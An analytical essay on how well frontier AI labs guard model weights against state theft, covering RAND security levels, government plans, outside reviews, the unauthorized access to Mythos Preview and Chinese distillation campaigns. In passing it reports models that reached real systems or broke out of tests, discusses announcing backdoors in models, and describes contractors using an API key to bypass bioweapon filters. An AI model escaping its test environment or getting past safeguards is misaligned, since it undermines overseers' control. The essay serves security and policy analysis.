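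Treating the weights separately from the rest of the project would mostly solve these problems. Deterrence requires a rival to be able to see what a lab is doing and stop it, but not to copy the result. A lab could protect its weights to SL5 and still let inspectors visit its data centers, which would remain vulnerable to a missile or a power cut. The paper already suggests inspections, possibly by AI systems that report whether a site is breaking the rules without revealing its secrets. It calls this idea speculative, and until inspections work, very strict security could indeed make a rival nervous. But that is a reason to develop inspections quickly, not to leave the weights easy to steal.

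Hendrycks and colleagues suggest one unusual way to make stolen weights less useful. A company could announce, truthfully or as a bluff, that it had hidden backdoors in its models, so that a thief could never fully trust them. This might discourage an army from relying on a stolen model, but it would do less to stop a laboratory from using one for research. The announcement might also put off paying customers.

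The plan is candid about the security gap because it depends so little on a lead. It calls for superpowers to compete over chip factories and drones rather than try to be the only country with capable AI, so it would still make sense if China stole the best American model. However, the executive summary calls for information security only against "rogue actors", and readers don't learn until the nonproliferation chapter that the plan gives up on keeping superpowers out.

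### Dominance in Washington

The White House released its *2025 AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The introduction describes a race for "global dominance" and compares it to the space race, according to the annotated text in *Noteworthy* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). It also warns that America must keep its advanced technologies from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors", which will take "constant vigilance".

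The recommendation for protecting the labs is much less detailed. The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies are to work with leading AI developers to help them guard against "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others". The recommendation is one sentence in a plan that CSET, a Georgetown University research center, counts at 23 pages in *Trump's Plan for AI*. It sets no security level or deadline and doesn't mention nation-states.

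The administration did write a stronger standard for the government's own use. Data centers that run AI for the military and intelligence agencies must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", and the White House recommends new technical standards for them. That would protect the secret information that officials give a model, but not other copies of the same model in commercial data centers. The standards on the agenda at NIST's July 2026 workshop could eventually help close this gap.

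How much a theft would hurt depends on what the administration means by dominance. Part of it is commercial. America's AI Action Plan predicts that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards, and it encourages American companies to release open-weight models, which need no protection from theft. China couldn't take over America's customers and data centers by copying a model's weights. But the plan also insists that America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world, and America would lose that position as soon as a rival had the same systems. Sacks, one of the three officials who wrote the plan, later estimated the American lead at less than a year.

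The plan also directs intelligence agencies to gather more information on foreign AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues expected states to do this, and Chinese agencies presumably have similar instructions, which makes the plan's single sentence on protecting American labs look even less adequate.

### What the June 2026 order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after AI models with strong hacking abilities appeared. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's alert *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the administration's stated policy includes protecting American intellectual property from "adversarial exploitation and theft". Most of the order concerns defending government systems and critical infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks.

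Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that Trump's order encourages, but doesn't require, developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models, and that it disclaims any intention of creating a licensing system. Early access could help officials understand what a thief would gain, but it could also give thieves new ways to reach the models, especially if partners received their own copies instead of using the developer's.

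The order places more requirements on federal agencies than on labs. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, report that agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. The attorney general must also prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That may deter criminals, but a Chinese intelligence officer working from Beijing has little reason to fear American prosecution.

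In mid-October the framework still wasn't public. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who was allowed to see it, and called it a de facto licensing system. It may contain strict rules on protecting weights, but outsiders can't count on that. Keeping particular defenses secret would be reasonable, but it is harder to justify hiding whether labs must meet any standard at all.

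The clearest legal duty is California's requirement that large developers follow their own safety frameworks. It holds developers only to what those frameworks promise, and Anthropic's doesn't promise to stop a national government that specifically targets the company.

### Does frankness cost outsiders anything?

Outsiders risk less than a lab does when they write about weak lab security. A company that admits to it may lose customers, worry investors and encourage attackers, whereas an alarming essay can make its writer famous. Aschenbrenner would have had the same reasons to write his chapter if the labs had been somewhat more secure than he thought. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in an appendix that it couldn't stop the most capable attackers. That admission is stronger evidence than longer, more vivid warnings from outside, because Anthropic knew its own systems and had good reasons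 to keep quiet.

But freedom from commercial risk doesn't fully explain which plans are candid. The White House doesn't sell AI models, so it could have described the labs' weaknesses without losing customers. Doing so would have hurt it politically, though, since voters might ask why a government that promises dominance hadn't done more to protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues had an incentive to be candid, because their plan works better if superpowers can get into each other's labs.

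Outsiders also find it easy to recommend remedies because they don't have to pay for them. The table compares what each text offers someone who wants to carry out a remedy.

| Text | Who would act | Attackers to stop | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | The labs, then the US government | The most capable states | Before human-level AI, perhaps 2027 or 2028 |
| *AI 2027*, as a forecast | The leading lab and the US government | The most capable states | Around the end of 2027 in the story |
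| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Companies and governments | Terrorists and insiders | None |
| White House plan, for labs | Federal agencies and developers | Hackers and insiders of unspecified strength | None |

Aschenbrenner's list is detailed enough to show what a secure lab would be like, but not specific enough for an official to turn into orders. The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart described in 2025, has come closer with its draft standard, because an auditor could eventually check a lab against it. Hendrycks and colleagues mix large ideas with very small ones, such as closing the blinds during internal presentations. (Aschenbrenner had complained that anyone could look through the labs' windows.) The small measures are easy to check but would do little to hinder a foreign intelligence service.

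Dean attached security levels to dates, a risk the others mostly avoided. His estimate will be visibly wrong if American labs are still at SL3 at the end of 2027 after a year of all-out government help. If that help never comes, the estimate will remain untested, and labs that want to stop a state from stealing from them will have to find out for themselves how long it takes.

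## Checking the documents against outside reviews and incidents

A lab's own staff write everything it publishes about its security. A reader can test a claim by asking what outsiders would have seen if it were false, and whether anyone was in a position to see it. If a lab claims that criminals can't reach its weights, a break-in by a small team is evidence against the claim. The lack of any foreign government boasting of a theft is almost no evidence that a lab is secure, because governments that steal secrets rarely announce it.

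The best evidence would be a report by skilled attackers who spent months trying to copy a lab's model weights and described how far they got. Failing that, there are publicly known incidents, the labs' spending, and press accounts of confidential reviews. Tracing evidence to its origin also helps, since ten news stories based on one article are still one piece of evidence.

### The Financial Times report

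On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

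Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, went further, telling the paper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well below what it takes to stop China. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen recommends cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees reach sensitive information. These measures could slow work on new models. Rosen also wanted the government to share classified threat assessments and lend the labs its experts, much as Anthropic had requested in March 2025.

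Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), saw a mismatch between what the labs say about risk and what they spend on security. She thought they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

The report's two main sources are anonymous, and Reuters could not independently verify the report. Neuberger isn't entirely independent of RAND's scale, since RAND thanked her among the experts who contributed to its 2024 report, but that has little bearing on her complaint about spending. Some retellings also exaggerate. The summary of Mehta's article describes both companies as below a "required" Level 3, but RAND's scale is voluntary and the two sources placed the companies at or just below that level.

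Two days before the report, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the systems that encrypt the world's data. Such discoveries give a foreign state another reason to make the labs a top-priority target. They could also be much easier to steal than a model, because a mathematical method might fit in an email.

### What an outsider can rate

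Anthropic disputed how the paper characterized the assessments. According to Faisal, the company said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise score, but it weakens some parts of the finding more than others.

Outsiders can often tell when a lab lacks a large security measure. SL4, for example, requires safeguards built into hardware and perhaps a different kind of data center. A lab that serves millions of customers from commercial clouds would struggle to make these changes without its suppliers and former employees knowing. Outside reviewers can therefore be fairly confident that a lab is below SL4.

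Outside reviews and incidents are much less useful for distinguishing a lab at SL3 from one just below it. The difference depends on things only someone inside can check: who can reach the weights on a given day, whether the software that resists copying works, and whether two layers of defense are independent.

Access to Anthropic's systems wouldn't necessarily have led RAND to give the company a higher score, because insiders know about failures as well as hidden defenses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August. For eleven months, a setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters and the usual logging on platforms where about 50,000 contractors talked to its models. Anthropic had missed the problem in its February Risk Report. RAND could hardly have found it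 from outside, so a review with full access might have produced a lower score.

A single rating per company also hides differences between copies of a model. EconoTimes notes that the level describes the labs, not their models. For example, Anthropic could protect Claude Gov on its classified clouds better than the similar models it sells commercially.

The Financial Times report is consistent with an earlier outside review. In 2025 Edouard and Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI found that thieves could steal models from existing top AI data centers, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. They thought the most advanced sites under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were probably vulnerable too. Edouard Harris warned that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets that can't be retrofitted" for the necessary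 security. If he is right, Dean's estimate of 12 months from SL3 to SL5 is too short for any lab that must first build new data centers.

### How the rating compares with the labs' own accounts

The rating for Anthropic is about what a careful reader of its policy would have expected. Its ASL-3 standard does not cover employees with lasting access to the weights or states that target the company. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop such employees, so a lab could fully meet Anthropic's standard and still fall just short of SL3.

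Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, is mostly about models that had reached real computer systems during tests. It also acknowledges that the company's security team had grown worried in early April. The team had determined that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses", partly because Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

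Anthropic responded by moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and pausing most new product features. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, so the rating may be partly out of date if the reviewers did their work before then. But Anthropic still judged in November that its security wasn't good enough for its next model, which makes a jump to SL4 very unlikely.

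The Financial Times report adds more to what the public knows about OpenAI, which doesn't use RAND's levels in its frameworks. The rating doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim to be a leader in AI security or its general promises of protection, because OpenAI never specified which attackers it could stop.

The rating covers only these two companies, so it is no evidence that Google is safer or less safe.

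### Borrowed access and break-ins

No lab or government has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a leading model. The publicly known incidents are less serious, though several exposed weaknesses a state could use.

The best-known incident began in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test Mythos Preview. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum also got access. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, explains that the group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from the AI training company Mercor. The group used Mythos Preview regularly,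 but not for cyberattacks.

In August Anthropic gave its own account of what was probably the same episode. A few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. For roughly two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. According to The Next Web, nobody took weights or customer data, or breached the company's core networks.

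This was unauthorized use, which is much less serious than weight theft. The contractors could use the model only through Anthropic's computers, and they lost access when the company closed the route. Anthropic could not have cut off someone who had copied the weights.

But Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip. If it couldn't detect contractors misusing one of its most sensitive models for two weeks, it might also miss a foreign intelligence service that was trying hard to stay hidden. (Anthropic probably monitors its weights more closely than its contractors' requests, so the comparison isn't exact.)

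David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, went further, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could reach Mythos Preview, "it's already been breached by China". That is a guess, and even if he is right, China may have had only the kind of access the contractors had. His argument about the number of people with access is better. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but he thought thousands of their employees probably had access, and a state could try to recruit any of them.

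In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting program, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), so this was a test rather than a theft. Getting into a company's systems is also much easier than getting several terabytes of weights out. Still, three people is a very small team for breaking into a leading AI lab. RAND's classes assume ten professionals for a criminal syndicate and 100 people for a standard state operation.

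The Hacktron break-in also raises a problem for RAND's scale, which sorts attackers by people, time and money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individual hackers. If so, a criminal group with a good model could do some of the work that RAND expected only from states. Defenses that met the SL3 goal against criminals in 2024 might no longer stop them in 2026.

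### Former spies on the payroll

Hiring is weaker evidence than a break-in, but it is harder to fake than a written statement about taking security seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times article from November on how technology companies are responding to foreign spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Its head of corporate security since August 2025, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA.

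Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice a deputy director of the CIA.

These companies clearly think spies are trying to get in. Constantin mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, which would pick up research ideas rather than model weights. In its stock market filing, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more. It also warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they joined. Amodei's essays on the democratic lead contain nothing as direct about spies inside his own company.

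The new staff could help most against the insiders that Anthropic's security standard excludes, which is an encouraging sign that the company's defenses extend beyond what it promises. Hiring them shows effort, but it doesn't show that security has improved. Mahairas had been at OpenAI for more than a year when the Financial Times reported OpenAI's rating, and if the rating is right, experienced people haven't been enough to get OpenAI clearly past SL3.

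### Why a theft could go unnoticed

In 2024 a security official at one lab told a colleague that Chinese theft wasn't a concern because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China, Edouard Harris told The Washington Times (2024). Harris had heard about the conversation from an insider. He and his brother were baffled that a lab would expect a state to show off what it had stolen.

A state could run a stolen model inside a hacking unit or a weapons laboratory and never release it. A Chinese lab could also use the model to produce training data or help with research, and the benefits would look like ordinary progress.

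A year with no detected theft is much stronger evidence that a lab's weights haven't been stolen if the lab has good monitoring. Suppose a state has a 20 percent chance of stealing the weights in a year, and the lab would notice half of all thefts. The chance of an unnoticed theft is then 10 percent, and the chance of no theft is 80 percent. If the lab notices nothing all year, the chance that the state has stolen the weights is 10 ÷ 90, or about 11 percent. If the lab would notice nine in ten thefts, that chance falls to 2 ÷ 82, or about 2 percent.

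Outsiders don't know how good any lab's monitoring is, and the labs may not know either. After discovering the eleven-month gap in its filters, Anthropic wrote that there was an increased likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". Anthropic was writing about safeguards against misuse, but the same caution makes sense for safeguards against theft.

Distillation makes the security official's test even less reliable. If a Chinese model behaved suspiciously like Claude today, the obvious explanation would be that its developer had trained it on Claude's answers. That explanation would usually be right, but it would also make a theft easy to hide.

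### Distillation on an industrial scale

By April 2026 distillation had become a diplomatic issue. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese companies of running distillation campaigns that let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan to stop these campaigns would have Chinese labs "shaking in their boots".

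In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) published a formal warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' AI development and believe it makes that development significantly faster and cheaper. They advised American labs to watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers.

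The agencies were less careful with dates, listing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI and Anthropic didn't release them until August and September 2025. This discrepancy doesn't undermine the main accusation, but it shows that government documents need checking as much as corporate ones.

Anthropic published more detailed figures the same month. The daily averages in the table assume that each campaign ran throughout the period given.

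| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

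Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. At its peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day. Alibaba used a fixed instruction to make Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, and used the results to help train its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group, which supports Uren's skepticism.

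These are Anthropic's own counts, and the company has an interest in them because it competes with these firms and campaigns for tighter export controls. The agencies' warning supports the general picture, but the agencies may have relied partly on data from the labs. The figures measure how much the Chinese companies took, but not how much their models improved as a result.

None of this involved stealing weights, so even perfect protection for them would not have stopped it.

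### Frank about theft, wrong about the lead

A rival can learn a lot from any model it can use, so it would not have to repeat all of the labs' research even if they kept their weights safe. A plan that assumes otherwise can overstate the lead, even if it admits that a state might steal the weights.

Suppose a lab keeps each new model private for two months, and a rival then needs five months to distill it and train a comparable one. The rival will never be more than seven months behind, even if it would have needed two years to match the model through its own research. Better security for the weights wouldn't lengthen this lead. The example is too pessimistic for abilities that distillation doesn't copy well, but it shows why an author who promises a lead of several years should also explain how the labs will limit distillation.

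Keeping a model private can help protect it from distillation, and so can good safeguards. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

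The more a lab holds back from release, the more its lead depends on protecting the weights. A lab that releases its best model immediately has little private capability to steal. If it keeps that model inside the company for a year, distillation may no longer be a threat, but a single theft could erase the whole year's lead. Amodei's proposals to slow down make theft more likely to matter, since labs would spend longer with powerful models that outsiders can't use.

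Distillation also makes the lead harder to measure. Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and presented the answers as the work of its own Kimi model. DeepSeek did something similar. Some people who thought they were judging a Chinese model were judging Claude, which would make China look closer than it was. Alex Stamos thought it possible that China was keeping a powerful model private, which would make China look further behind than it was.

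An author can't remove the uncertainty about how long the lead is, but can show how much the plan depends on the estimate. If the plan needs six months for safety work and the best estimate of the lead is seven, overestimating the lead by two months would leave the work a month short, even if nobody steals anything.

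## Whether relying on a lead while excluding state attackers can be defended

A company seems to contradict itself if its strategy depends on staying ahead of China but its security standard doesn't cover Chinese spies who target it. This charge applies most directly to Anthropic, which relies on a lead more than Google does and says more clearly than OpenAI which attackers its standard doesn't cover. The closest published version of the charge is ailabwatch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, which is aimed at all three developers. It argues that if a rival can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, the model's developer can't put much effort into safety without losing the race.

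### The charge, premise by premise

Written out in full, the charge has four premises:

1. The plan needs a lead over a particular state.
2. That state can steal the model weights.
3. A theft would remove enough of the lead to defeat the plan.
4. The plan's author knows this and goes ahead anyway.

Anthropic's statements mostly support the claim that it needs a lead. In *2028*, Anthropic writes that a good transition to powerful AI "depends in part on where the most capable systems are built first". Because this dependence is only partial, a theft could badly damage the plan without ruining it. Hardly anyone disputes that China could steal the weights, and Anthropic said in August that no frontier developer could stop the most capable state attackers.

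The third premise is easier to attack. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. If so, China could steal a model and still lack the computing power to make full use of it. But this argument is weakest when the leader has slowed down for safety, as Amodei now recommends, so it supports Anthropic's 2025 strategy better than its current one.

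There is good evidence that Anthropic knows about the problem. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, had earlier helped METR develop the idea of such policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls thinking even then that stopping states from stealing weights was unachievable if transformative AI arrived very soon. He supported the goal anyway, hoping companies would start working toward it and eventually "figure something out".

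Anthropic's current dates also pose a problem. Anthropic says in the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap that its AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to finish most of a broad set of security improvements by July 2027, but doesn't say that these would stop a state. The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. If all three dates are right, Anthropic could have an extremely valuable model for a year or more before anyone knows how to keep a determined state from getting it.

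Even so, the four premises are consistent with one another. People reasonably rely on things that might fail, and a plan with a 50 percent chance of success can be the best one available. To show that Anthropic is unreasonable, a critic also has to show that it had a better option or led readers to think the lead was safer than it is. The defenses below mostly dispute one of those two points.

### Asking the government for help

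One defense is that no company can stop a top state alone, so the honest course is to say so and ask for help. This defense accepts that China can steal the weights today but holds that this could change. The Cipher Brief carried a version of the argument, saying that AI companies "cannot secure" unreleased models alone. Karnofsky makes a similar point about the best-resourced state attackers, quoting RAND's 2024 view that SL5 would probably require government help.

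The defense is sound but limited. A company can't grant security clearances or order an intelligence agency to share what it knows about Chinese operations. Nevo proposes a national program on hardware, software, personnel and facilities, much of which no single lab could carry out. Anthropic asked for some of this government help in March 2025 and has since admitted that its defenses fall short.

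But this defense supports only the claim that democracies can use their lead to slow down if the government helps guard the weights. That is much weaker than the claim without the condition, and the condition isn't met. The White House's 2025 plan has one sentence on protecting labs, and its June 2026 order relies on voluntary cooperation.

A conditional strategy should also cover what happens if the condition fails. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He could add a similar sentence about theft, for example that if government help didn't arrive by a certain date, Anthropic would assume China had its best model and plan its safety work accordingly. That might mean planning for a shorter slowdown or putting more effort into a deal with China. Readers don't currently know whether Anthropic would change anything if the help didn't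 come.

GovAI makes the related criticism that if Anthropic can't act because its competitors won't, then by its own logic it should push much harder for rules that bind all of them. In early 2026, GovAI thought Anthropic's efforts to do this lagged behind. Amodei has since called for legislation, which partly answers the criticism. However, Anthropic's framework for legislation leaves out the obvious request, a requirement that every frontier developer reach SL4 by a fixed date, with government help.

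War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) argues for serious security measures without delay. It argues against the light-touch view that companies need no onerous rules because they already want to avoid Chinese domination. The article has the better case, because a lab would bear only part of the harm from a theft. The lab might lose customers, but the country would lose whatever safety or military advantage the lead was supposed to provide.

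Government help may not be enough, either. A talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of the F-35 fighter jet. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone, and China still stole designs. If anything, the example understates the risk, because China would have had to build the aircraft from the stolen designs, whereas stolen weights are already a working model.

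The word "impossible" can also be stretched too far. RAND applied it only to SL5, not to SL4, the level meant to stop a state's routine operations. A lab that stays near SL3 can honestly say it is unable to stop China's best effort, but it has to defend its exposure to China's ordinary efforts on other grounds, usually cost.

### A slower lead or an unguarded one

Karnofsky is the bluntest about what protecting against state attackers would require. In February 2026 he wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, the capabilities that called for such protection. He saw no plausible way to have it in time except by pausing AI development, "potentially for years", or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. For instance, Anthropic might have to restrict its models to very limited settings. He thought the measures needed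 against the best-resourced states were incompatible, in the near term, with being a "high-velocity" AI company.

He also thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to slow down like this alone, because some companies not far behind would treat its pause as an opportunity. ailabwatch, although much more critical of the labs, agrees that a company adopting SL5 alone would become less competitive, except perhaps for government work. The blog adds that a lab can't easily prove how secure it is, so even labs that wanted to tighten security together would suspect each other of cutting corners.

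Someone making this defense can accept all four premises and still argue that Anthropic had no better option, because a lab that slowed down to protect its lead could lose the lead by doing so.

The strength of the defense depends on how large the slowdown would be, and there are few published figures. In its roadmap, Anthropic reports building prototypes of its main workflows under "extreme security practices" and spending most of the effort measuring how much these would reduce productivity, but it hasn't published the results. In May, after initial discussions, it was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, which is when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

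The sacrifices that labs are publicly known to have made are much smaller. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on pushing the frontier for its six-week pretraining delay. OpenAI paused training runs for two weeks after its models broke out of a test, "yet we did not lose to China, curious", as thezvi remarks. Neither pause achieved anything close to SL5, but they show that leading labs can stop for weeks without disaster. They are also weak evidence against Karnofsky's prediction that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety policy, though he may not consider six weeks significant.

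Money isn't the main obstacle. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November stock market listing, according to the Associated Press, while RAND's upper limit for a state's top-priority operation is $1 billion. A defender may well have to spend many times more than an attacker, because it has to guard every route and the attacker needs only one. Money can't quickly buy specialized hardware that doesn't exist yet, or restore the hours researchers lose to stricter procedures.

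Whether a slower, secured lead is worth more depends on how much of the lead the plan needs. Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is nine months, the plan needs six months for safety work, and a theft before that work ends would ruin the plan. Suppose also that the chance of such a theft is 50 percent without better security and 10 percent with it.

| Delay for security | Lead left for safety work | Chance of theft | Chance the plan works |
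|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 50% | 50% |
| 6 weeks | 7.5 months | 10% | 90% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 10% | 90% |
| 4 months | 5 months | 10% | 0% |

A delay of up to three months uses only time that the plan didn't need, so any real improvement in security justifies it. A longer delay makes the plan fail even if the weights are perfectly safe. With a seven-month lead, about the recent average, the limit would be one month. So Karnofsky is right that a pause of years would defeat a plan like Amodei's, unless China slowed down too. But the same reasoning supports shorter delays if they greatly reduce the risk, which six weeks might not do.

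The table assumes that every American lab makes the same trade. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so if only one lab took three months, it might lose first place to a less secure competitor. China could then steal the competitor's model, and the careful lab would have given up its position without making the democratic lead any safer. This is the best argument for relying on a lead before labs are protected against state attackers, and it is hard to answer.

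Slower research is a much weaker argument against preparing for SL5 than against adopting it now. ailabwatch suggests that labs work toward "SL5 optionality", the ability to turn on SL5 quickly when a model needs it. A lab could plan buildings, order hardware and recruit staff while its researchers carried on at nearly full speed, so most of the early cost would be money, which the leading labs have. The blog's impression from talking to security specialists is that doing the whole job in less than a couple of years would be prohibitively expensive. It also expects AI to speed up some of the work, and suggests starting with the parts that AI won't help with much. The draft SL5 standard follows similar reasoning and concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce.

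Anthropic has done some of this, but not as its top priority. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its moonshot security projects from mid-May to the end of September to speed up a long list of smaller improvements. Karnofsky had worried that concentrating on weights caused the company to neglect this "unsexy" side of security. Putting the smaller improvements first is defensible because they stop more attackers sooner, but the few attackers they won't stop are the greatest threat to a plan that depends on a lead. By October Anthropic had listed the controls it would need for extreme security and begun introducing them, although it had put off the matching physical protections.

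Labs also use competition to justify exceptions in their frameworks. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Public notice is a good condition, and ailabwatch would go further by having every lab say what security it would choose if it had no competitors. Anthropic now does something similar by recommending roughly SL4 to the industry. This makes the cost defense fairly strong for Anthropic's policy, because readers can see both what Anthropic thinks is necessary and what it is prepared to do alone. The defense is weaker for Amodei's essays on the lead, which don't make the same comparison.

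### What secrecy can justify

A lab might also say that it can't discuss its weaknesses without helping attackers. This mainly defends the lab's silence. But the lab may also have better protection, or a better plan for responding to a theft, than its critics can see, so they can't infer from its documents that it is going ahead without a plan.

Some secrecy is justified. A lab shouldn't publish a list of unpatched systems, the names of people who can approve access to the weights, or the size of transfer that would set off an alarm, because each of these would save an intruder time. But a lab can say that its security standard doesn't cover states that target the company without showing a spy how to get in.

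Publicly admitting the security gap could still encourage attacks. A government choosing between targets might try harder if it knew that a lab didn't expect to stop it, so a lab might prefer to let attackers overestimate its defenses. But bluffing works badly against an attacker who can test those defenses, and a leading cyber power runs enough operations to do so. The bluff would also mislead legislators, investors and allied governments, who can't test the lab's defenses.

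Anthropic removes some details from the public version of its roadmap, partly to avoid "giving too much information about our current protections to threat actors". It shares the complete version with its board, all full-time employees and the trust that helps oversee the company. The redactions fit Anthropic's security standard well, because they should still work against criminals, who are the attackers it promises to stop. They do less against a state, because an intelligence service could read the complete version by recruiting one of those employees.

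Timing can resolve some of the conflict. Security researchers often report a software flaw privately and publish it once a fix is available, and a lab can do the same with its own failures. Anthropic closed off the contractors' unauthorized access to Mythos Preview in April and described the episode in August. This is harder to do with a weakness that will take years to repair, such as having no defense against states, because waiting for the fix would keep the public uninformed for as long as the information matters. In that case a lab can tell the public which attackers it can't stop and give the details only to the government.

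### The penalty for admitting it

Companies may keep these documents vague to avoid criticism rather than to protect secrets. A lab that admits a weakness gives its critics much more to quote than a competitor that promises "appropriate" security, and if candor draws more criticism, companies will learn to be vague.

There is some evidence that a company's candor about security can be used against it. In August Anthropic disclosed that it had left some of its safeguards off for months, and The Next Web covered the disclosure under a headline about 133 million chats and switched-off bioweapon filters. In December, when Anthropic objected that RAND had rated its security without seeing its internal systems, Faisal cited the company's own statement that no frontier developer could stop the most sophisticated attackers. OpenAI had published no equivalent statement that a journalist could cite.

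Reactions to the new Responsible Scaling Policy were harsher. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, wrote that he would probably feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy, in a remark quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the LessWrong comments on Karnofsky's post, one reader accused Anthropic of breaking "a meaningful promise" that people had relied on when choosing careers. Another thought the company should be "screaming from the rooftops" if incentives were forcing it to give up things that mattered for human survival.

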